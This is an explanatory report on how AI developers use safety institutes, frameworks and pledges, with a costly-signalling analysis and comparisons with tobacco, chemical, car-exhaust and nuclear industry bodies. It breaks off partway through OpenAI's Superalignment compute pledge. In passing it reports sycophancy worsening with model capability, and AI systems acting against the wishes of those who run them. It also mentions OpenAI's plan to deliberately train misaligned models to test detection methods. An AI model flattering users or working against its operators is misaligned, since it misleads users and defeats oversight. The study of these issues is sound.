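# How AI developers use safety institutes and safety promises, and how to tell whether these change what they do

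## Why AI developers advertise safety, and what would show that it changes them

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. A developer is a company that trains such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Developers sell access to their models to the public and businesses, and most also say the technology could do serious harm. Possible harms include bad advice from chatbots, help for people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, and systems that act on their own against the wishes of the people who run them. AI safety is the effort to prevent such harms.

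Much of that effort goes through safety bodies. A safety body is any team, institute, committee, forum or outside assessor that a developer creates, funds or admits for the sake of safety. There are five main kinds:

- An internal team consists of employees who test models or study how to control them. Managers set its budget and its share of the company's computing power, and they can dissolve it.
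- A company institute is a research group with a name and a public voice of its own whose staff are on the developer's payroll. The Anthropic Institute is an example.
- A board committee consists of directors who review safety decisions. It can overrule managers if the company's rules give it that power and its members are willing to use it.
- A joint industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, draws its money and its members from several competing developers.
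- An embedded assessor is a person from an outside organisation who works inside a developer with access to internal systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had six people in that position at Anthropic by October 2026, according to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*.

Developers also publish safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A system card is released with a particular model and describes that model's tests and known risks.

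Safety institutes and safety promises can change what a developer builds or when it releases a product, but they can also win trust without changing anything. Safety branding means presenting a company as careful about AI risk in order to win trust, whether or not the claim is true. True and false claims often look the same from outside the company.

### Why outsiders go by reputation

A customer can find out fairly quickly whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger design a pathogen or whether it misbehaves in one conversation out of a million. The evidence for that is in the developer's test results and incident logs. Economists call a product a "credence good" when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and the safety of a frontier model fits that description well.

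So buyers go by reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, argues that customers can observe the reputation of a firm or an industry more readily than the quality of a single product. Where companies share a reputation, one that takes fewer precautions benefits from its competitors' higher standards. They also share the damage when something goes wrong. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could hurt its own business, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News. A developer therefore has reason both to be seen as more careful than its rivals and to work with them to protect the industry's reputation.

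### What each audience can give

Customers give revenue. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how far that revenue rewards safety, using a model with one developer and several competing client firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot. When the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's name suffers and the developer's does not. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

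c = a + b / n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the weight of the accidents that imperfect training causes, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how fast extra data helps. The developer chooses its safety training first and bargains over fees afterwards. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it, and the developer has a reason to invest even though it bears none of the damage itself. But bargaining splits the saving. The developer may for that reason invest less than would maximise either the industry's profits or the welfare of everyone in the market.

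Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers seem least likely to pay developers to reduce. A travel agency, for example, has little reason to pay more for an AI model that is less likely to help someone attack a power grid.

Customers still care about the general impression. In a September 2026 Morningstar interview, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst said of Anthropic that safety is "central to its brand" and listed damaged trust among business customers as one consequence of an incident. But advertising safety is also risky. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) describes how airlines found that naming a fear about themselves did them more harm than staying silent.

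Recruits bring scarce skills, and some choose an employer for its conduct. Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable systems, left in May 2024, complaining that management had not given the team the resources it had promised. Leike then joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to the site The State of AI, the researcher Jacob Coxon also joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and resigned within the year over the risks that AI companies were taking. Unlike customers, recruits can see how a developer behaves once they work there, so misleading them is risky if they are free to talk when they leave.

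Investors, who provide capital, may value care because it means fewer lawsuits and bans, but they may also worry about a company that would give up sales for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. In it, the founders call the company "deeply values-driven". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, described a tension between Anthropic's wish for money to race towards more autonomous AI and its admission that capability could outrun safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was claiming a grand mission while trying to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.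 If he is right, investors reward the appearance of care up to about the point where care starts to cost money.

Governments can give developers time or lighter rules. In June 2026 the US government asked developers to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the White House on September 29, technology leaders signed a voluntary accord that President Trump described as "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

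Signing the accord did not shield companies from scrutiny. One day later, news came that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The agency's subpoenas in October covered marketing materials as well as safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight US states sued OpenAI in the same week. Their complaint, as Neely, a former lawyer, pointed out, is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. No court has yet tested this legal theory. Regulators can therefore use the safety claims that attract customers as evidence against the company that made them.

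### Ordinary companies, or companies with a mission

Many critics hold that outsiders should treat developers as ordinary profit-seeking companies, whatever their founders say. They argue that only large investors and cloud computing companies can pay to keep a developer at the frontier, and that these funders expect a return. In their view, a developer that turns down revenue for safety will lose its funding to one that does not. The developers left at the frontier will then be those that act like profit-maximisers, and their safety bodies will last only as long as they cost little.

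Anthropic's finances give this some support. The company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's income depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A long pause would therefore reduce its income but leave most of its costs in place.

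Defenders of the developers reply that founders and staff have aims besides profit. Anthropic says in its filing that it takes a different approach from "a typical company", but this is weak evidence on its own because any company could write it. Coxon's testimony is stronger evidence because he was leaving when he gave it. He called the safety work at Anthropic sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This supports both the defenders and their critics, since people can be sincere and still work under incentives that defeat their efforts.

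Advertising safety can also make even a purely profit-seeking developer more careful, because a company that has sold itself as safe has more to lose from an accident than one that never made the claim. Anthropic told investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its business. But fear for its reputation only gives a company reason to prevent harms that outsiders would notice and could trace to it. That fear does much less to discourage cutting corners in private, or to prevent a disaster so rare that nobody in management expects to be there when it happens.

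Outsiders cannot determine a founder's motives, and they may not need to. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warned against treating every misleading signal as deliberate, because then nobody can question what a signal means without accusing the sender of bad intentions. It is more useful to look for conduct that a company careless about safety would not have copied.

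### Costly signals

An audience learns nothing from a declaration of good intent unless such declarations reliably go together with good behaviour. Rosenstock asks how hard a signal is to fake. A company can send an easily faked signal without changing what it does, but sending one that is hard to fake may force it out of the race.

The economics comes from Michael Spence, who in 1973 studied employers trying to identify able applicants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the condition: education can sort applicants if it costs the less able enough more than the able that they have no incentive to pretend. For developers, an act is a costly signal when

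cost to a careful company < benefit < cost to a careless one

The left half makes the act worth doing for a careful company, and the right half keeps a careless one from copying it. In an invented example, a reputation for safety is worth $50m. Publishing a safety report costs any company $5m, but delaying a launch costs the careful company $40m and the careless one $200m.

| Act | Value of reputation | Careful company's net gain | Careless company's net gain | Result |
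|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $50m | +$45m | +$45m | Both publish; readers learn nothing |
| Delay | $50m | +$10m | −$150m | Only the careful company delays |
| Delay | $30m | −$10m | −$170m | Neither delays |
| Delay | $250m | +$210m | +$50m | Both delay; readers learn nothing |

The last two rows show that the meaning of a signal depends on how much reputation is worth. When reputation is worth little, even a careful company skips the delay, so the absence of a signal does not prove carelessness. When it is worth a great deal, as it may be just before a share sale, a careless company gains by imitating acts that only a careful one would have found worthwhile a year earlier.

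The example also assumes that delay hurts the careless company more. This is true if each company must wait until its model passes a demanding test, because the careful company has already done most of the work needed to pass and the careless one hasn't started. If both companies simply wait three months, both lose three months of sales.

Real cases are harder to judge because outsiders rarely know the costs. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners instead. Holding back a company's most capable model looks expensive, and a careless rival might well have sold it. But giving partners access may have preserved some of the model's commercial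 value, and outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

Promises work a little differently, because the cost arrives only if the company breaks them. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in an October 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals in this way: statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. They described four mechanisms:

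- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and continue, as with long-running verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

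Tying hands is the cheapest of the four and the most common among developers. It satisfies the inequality if somebody enforces the promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking a promise costs $100m. A careful company expects to break it one time in ten, so its expected cost is $10m, while a careless company expects to break it nine times in ten, so its expected cost is $90m. If the reputation gained by promising is worth $50m, only the careful company benefits from making the promise. Without the penalty, the expected cost is zero for both, so both will promise.

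*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) builds that penalty into a model of companies racing to develop AI. Each company can agree to act safely or refuse. Companies that agree and then act unsafely risk punishment, either from the partner that kept its word or from an outside institution. Companies that refused don't risk punishment for acting unsafely, because they were at least "honest" about it. Such commitments might spare an industry heavier regulation. But an accord that binds its signatories only morally lacks the punishment the model depends on, unless courts or consumer protection agencies provide it.

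### "Safetywashing"

Critics use the term safety-washing for AI developers presenting themselves as more committed to safety than they are. One commenter recalled people in AI ethics already talking about it in 2018, but the term became more widely used after *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post borrowed the idea from greenwashing and gave the example of the oil company Chevron, which spent little on keeping up a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. (A footnote acknowledges that this claim comes from one book and may be misleading.) *Safetywashing* predicted that AI projects would increasingly present themselves as friendlier than they were to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

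The post also grants that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, whatever the hotel's motive. A safety team that a company set up for show may also do useful research.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) defined the term narrowly enough to measure, as passing off a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. From the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, they extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical.

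Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and several well-known safety benchmarks correlated with capability more strongly than that. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, had a weak to moderate negative correlation with capability. Sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they prefer, got worse as models became more capable.

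A developer could therefore train a bigger model, watch a "safety" score go up and advertise the increase. Ren and colleagues gave public relations as one cause of this practice and expected it to be strongest under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. They also blamed the custom of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety research, and researchers' wish to please grantmakers. Their result weakens a developer's claim to have done something extra for safety. The benchmarks still have some value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better however the improvement came about.

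The paper's results are dated because the models it tested, among them Llama-2 and Mixtral, are now far behind the frontier. Ren and colleagues themselves advised measuring the correlations again as training methods changed. The debate has since moved from scores towards developers' conduct, and people again use the word in its wider sense. Forum writers were still linking to the 2022 post in March 2026, one of them in an attack on how AI evaluation works. That September, a columnist in Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*, in the Turkish business press, applied the word to executives who warn about their own products, and proposed judging them by how much growth, speed and profit they would give up.

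### Five questions for any safety body or promise

The columnist's test is close to the inequality above, but applying it to a particular institute or pledge requires more detail. Five questions provide most of that detail.

1. Was the promise specific enough to fail? Nobody can catch a company breaking a promise to "take safety seriously". A promise to run a named test before every release is one that outsiders can check, and a careless company takes a risk in making it.

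2. Who controls money, appointments and publication? A developer that pays a body's staff and picks its head can steer it without ever giving an order. With outside assessors much depends on the redaction right, the developer's right to have material removed from a report before publication. At Anthropic, Neely notes, METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but Anthropic decides what falls into the permitted categories.

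3. Can the body stop or delay anything? Many bodies can only advise. Where a body does have a veto on paper, the thing to look for is a release that it held up.

4. What happened when compliance became expensive? Most promises cost almost nothing in their first year. The informative moment comes later, when a rival has launched a better model or a large customer objects to a restriction.

5. What would have happened without it? A developer may keep a promise that lawsuits or customers would have forced on it anyway. The best check is a comparison group, meaning similar companies without the body or promise, which is how researchers have judged safety programmes in older industries. There are few frontier developers and they copy one another, so a clean comparison is rarely available. The nearest substitute is a dated record of what the company planned to do before the safety body objected.

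## Industry research bodies before AI: tobacco, chemicals, nuclear power and car exhaust

Older industries also set up safety bodies, and researchers have had decades to study them. Four American examples are relevant to AI. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee and the Health Effects Institute paid for research into whether a product was harming people. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) set standards for how companies ran their plants. The tobacco committee is now a well-known example of sham science, and Responsible Care did not get its members to pollute less. Most people who have looked at the Health Effects Institute and INPO think they worked, though the evidence is weaker than their reputations suggest.

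### Tobacco: research that kept a question open

By the end of 1953, medical researchers had linked smoking to the steep rise in lung cancer. The heads of the biggest US cigarette companies turned to John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because science could also create doubt. In January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in newspaper advertisements across the country. They promised to support research into tobacco and health, and said they put people's health above every other business consideration.

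The companies supplied all the money. A well-known geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, became scientific director, and a board of scientists awarded grants to university researchers. Many grants funded basic cancer research that could not have settled whether cigarettes caused the disease. Hill & Knowlton stayed closely involved throughout. Karen Miller's history of the firm, quoted in the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, calls the committee's early history "indivisible from" the firm's own. The firm also published a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, as its associate scientific director.

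Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on giving academic scientists a conflict of interest. Scientists could do honest work, for example on the genetics of tumours, while the companies pointed to their grants as proof that the question was still open. Brandt has taken a side in this history, since he was an expert witness for the government in its case against Philip Morris (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*). But the companies' own papers, which came out through whistleblowers and lawsuits, support him. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that these papers show the companies knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive while they paid for research that denied a link with cancer.

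The companies treated voluntary promises in much the same way. A 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company showed that the industry knew its voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* explains that companies promoted the codes anyway to head off binding rules and gain access to governments.

Scholars published the first research based on the internal documents in 1995, four decades after the committee was founded. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, and a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from re-creating it.

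### Car exhaust: money from both sides

The Health Effects Institute also takes an industry's money to study whether that industry's product makes people ill. But since its founding in 1980, carmakers have paid only about half of its core budget, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has paid the other half. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee reviews the results and writes a commentary, and the institute publishes both, regardless of which funder they favor. If the carmakers withdrew over an unwelcome result, their reason would be obvious, and the institute would still have the EPA's half of the funding.

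The best-known test of this arrangement began with a study the institute had not commissioned. In the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the cleanest. The EPA relied on this finding in 1997, when it set its first limits on fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and factories. Industry groups attacked the study and demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

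The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, checked the data against the original records, reran the analysis, and tried other statistical models and explanations for the gap in deaths. It reported in 2000 that the death rate was 28% higher, almost the same as in the original analysis. It also found that the risk was greatest among people with less education.

A body that drew half its core budget from carmakers upheld a finding that justified tighter limits on exhaust. This is good evidence of independence, but it is one famous case with no comparison group. The EPA had already set its limits, so the reanalysis helped defend an existing rule. It did not satisfy every opponent, and a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the data as late as 2013.

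### Chemicals: members against non-members

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is the best measured of the four. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Nash compared such codes across industries and noted that trade associations impose them only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

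The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but none limited how much a company could emit. One code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

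King and Lenox could check the results because US law has made factories report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest formed the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored it on how far it was above or below the prediction. Their main model of yearly improvement in that score was

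improvement = β·x + δ·RC + ε

where x stands for traits such as a firm's size and starting emissions, β for the weights on those traits, RC is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and ε covers whatever the data miss. The number of interest is δ, the difference that goes with membership. For firms it came out at −0.045, so members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small next to the usual variation between firms (a standard deviation of about 0.4), but it was unlikely to be chance.

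The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but that total alone can't show whether Responsible Care worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to reduce non-members' emissions, perhaps because critics turned their attention to companies that had stayed out. If they are right, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefits, because it affected both groups.

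#### The selection problem

Companies chose whether to join, and those that did were already different. King and Lenox found that members were larger, better known and more polluting for their size than non-members. If companies that find pollution hard to cut join to deflect criticism or get advice, they would have improved slowly anyway, and δ makes the programme look worse than it is. If companies that were about to clean up anyway join to advertise it, δ makes the programme look better than it is. In both cases membership is correlated with ε, so δ combines the effect of joining with the effect of existing differences between members and non-members.

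King and Lenox dealt with this by giving each firm its own baseline (a fixed-effects model), so that each firm's record inside the programme was compared with its own record outside it. The estimate was still negative, but it could now have been due to chance. Such a model can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this test too weak and distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size. They used instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. They could find some because a company joins as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant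 in New Jersey. That makes joining cheaper for the company, so its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. For single-plant companies, they used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learned in New Jersey in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's instruments passed tests that could have exposed bad ones, but no test can prove an instrument good. If the assumption is wrong, membership would look better than it was, at least in the Dow example.

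The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, gave a range from a 2% cut to a 12% increase, with no clear average effect. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but both versions suggest that the programme cut pollution by little, if at all.

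#### Accidents and auditors

However, the same two economists also found that Responsible Care prevented accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Even that smaller reduction saved about $180 million a year.

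A likely reason for the difference is that an accident hurts the company that has it, by stopping production, wrecking equipment and getting into the news. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may never find out the source. Shared advice can be enough when a company already wants the result, but it is much less useful otherwise.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later listed impartial compliance checks among the common features of effective programmes. Responsible Care brought in outside auditors and made certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found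 no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents among 1,136 facilities. Auditors can only check whether a company meets the programme's standard, and the original codes set no limit on emissions.

Responsible Care did better at winning approval. When King and Lenox's findings made the news in 2002, a defender of the programme pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised it as a leading initiative (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

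### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Companies that ran reactors saw that another accident anywhere could close every reactor, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One chief executive told the others that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account, takes its title from that remark and treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation.

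The US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. It reported that, at the time, about 20 inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the inspectors were permanent staff, and the others came on loan from the industry, though nobody on a short loan could inspect their own employer. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown.

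Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade. Anyone with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a passage from Rees in which one chief executive calls this "management by embarrassment". The industry's mutual insurer also used the grades to charge safer sites less, and a company that left INPO risked losing its cover.

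INPO, which the industry funded, kept its reports secret so that its inspectors would write more frankly. At first it sent each report to the whole industry, and inspectors softened their language because chief executives were nervous about who might read it. INPO's own chief executive said the inspectors became blunter when each report went only to the plant's owner. INPO's founders had wanted directors from outside the industry, but gave up the idea because the companies would not have accepted such a board's authority. The industry's own executives ran INPO instead, and it told the public almost nothing about individual plants.

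The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could still force out a company's management. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job, but the company did little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut, and an industry panel set up by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. In 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

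People disagree about what made INPO effective. Executives tended to credit their own involvement, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said outright that it was not federal authority. Rees instead emphasized the regulator, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom fits Rees's view better, since INPO had complained for years before the regulator closed the plant. But INPO also limited the regulator's role. In the mid-1980s, the regulator held back from judging how companies managed their plants and deferred to INPO instead, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022).

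#### How strong the evidence is

US reactors ran for about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and for more than 90% by 2010. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after the accident than before it, and fell most at the plants that had performed worst. An index of safety and performance compiled by INPO, the industry's own body, nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

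They also list other changes over those decades. The regulator reformed its own oversight, and the industry's research institute developed standard safety guidelines. Mergers reduced the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to about 25 and put reactors under more experienced ones. Some states and new electricity markets began paying companies more for plants that ran more of the time. Several of these changes would raise running time even if no one cared about safety.

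Nobody can separate these causes the way King and Lenox tried to, because every US nuclear company joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about concentrated industries in general. INPO's good reputation therefore rests on weaker evidence than Responsible Care's poor one. The Peach Bottom case is stronger evidence than the trends because the record shows what the company was doing before INPO and the regulator intervened. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, have accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

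### Which features mattered

| Body | Who paid | Who controlled what the public saw | Penalties | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco committee | Cigarette companies | The companies and their public relations firm | None | Weak |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and carmakers, about half each | The institute, which publishes all results | None | EPA |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | The companies, which graded themselves | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | EPA, but it did not enforce the codes |
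| INPO | Nuclear companies | INPO, which kept grades secret | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, shutdown through the regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The Health Effects Institute differed from the tobacco committee in its split funding and its control of publication. Unlike Responsible Care in the 1990s, INPO had penalties that hurt and a regulator that could shut a plant. Funding and publication don't explain the difference between those two programs, since companies paid for both and INPO was highly secretive.

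This fits what the bodies were for. Outsiders can use research only if they trust the choice of questions and can see the answers, so money and publication matter most for a research body. A body meant to change how companies behave can work in private, as long as somebody makes bad behaviour expensive. This means that, of the five questions to ask about any safety body, the one about money and publication matters most for a developer's research institute, and the ones about stopping things and about cost matter most for a safety framework. Four cases can't prove this, especially as people remember these four because of how they turned out.

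### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nuclear companies had little to lose by helping each other. Regulators set the prices that most of them charged, they mostly sold power in separate areas, and an engineer on loan from another company was not a spy. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. The oil spill commission saw the same obstacle in offshore drilling, where it expected companies to worry about showing their technology to rivals and about breaking competition law. (A planned standards authority for AI takes its model from the financial industry instead.)

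AI developers may also not face the kind of threat that kept nuclear operators cooperating through INPO. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can get its electricity from other sources, so one accident could end nuclear power. Banks felt no such fear before the 2008 financial crisis, because everyone regarded finance as essential. AI developers may end up in the same position as more of the economy comes to depend on their models. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a developer for misleading customers, but it does not license models the way the nuclear regulator licenses reactors.

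Tobacco is a poor comparison for a different reason. Cigarette companies denied a harm that researchers had already measured, whereas AI developers talk openly about dangers, some of which are still to come. A developer that wanted to mislead people would have more reason to exaggerate how well it was handling the risk than to deny the risk.

The chemical studies would be the hardest to repeat for AI. King and Lenox had ten years of legally required reports from thousands of factories, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Only a few companies train frontier models, and there is no public inventory of the harm each one does.

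## OpenAI's safety teams and release committee, 2023 to 2026

Like older industries, OpenAI has set up safety bodies both to do research and to change how the company behaves. The Superalignment team, created in 2023, studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It lasted ten months and by most accounts never got the computing power that OpenAI had promised. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors formed in 2024, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. According to its chair, the committee has twice asked OpenAI to delay a model, but OpenAI hasn't said which models or for how long.

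### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Existing methods relied on people supervising models, and Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail once models were much smarter than their supervisors.

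They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and run it on a huge scale. Along the way, they would use AI to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone, and to search models automatically for bad behaviour. They would test these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

All this required many specialised chips, so OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power. The promise was harder to check than the figure made it look. The 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", so the amount would not grow if the company bought more after July 2023. OpenAI said it would spend it "over the next four years" but gave no schedule. It also pledged the computing power to the problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no clear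 claim to all of it.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much this mattered. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of capacity in the first year and tripled its capacity every year, to 3, 9 and then 27 units. That makes 40 units over four years. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its first-year capacity and held it for all four years, the problem's share of the total would be

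(4 × 0.2) / (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 0.8 / 40 = 2%

The table compares this with other readings.

| What OpenAI provides | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of first-year capacity, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of first-year capacity, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
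| 1% of first-year capacity for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

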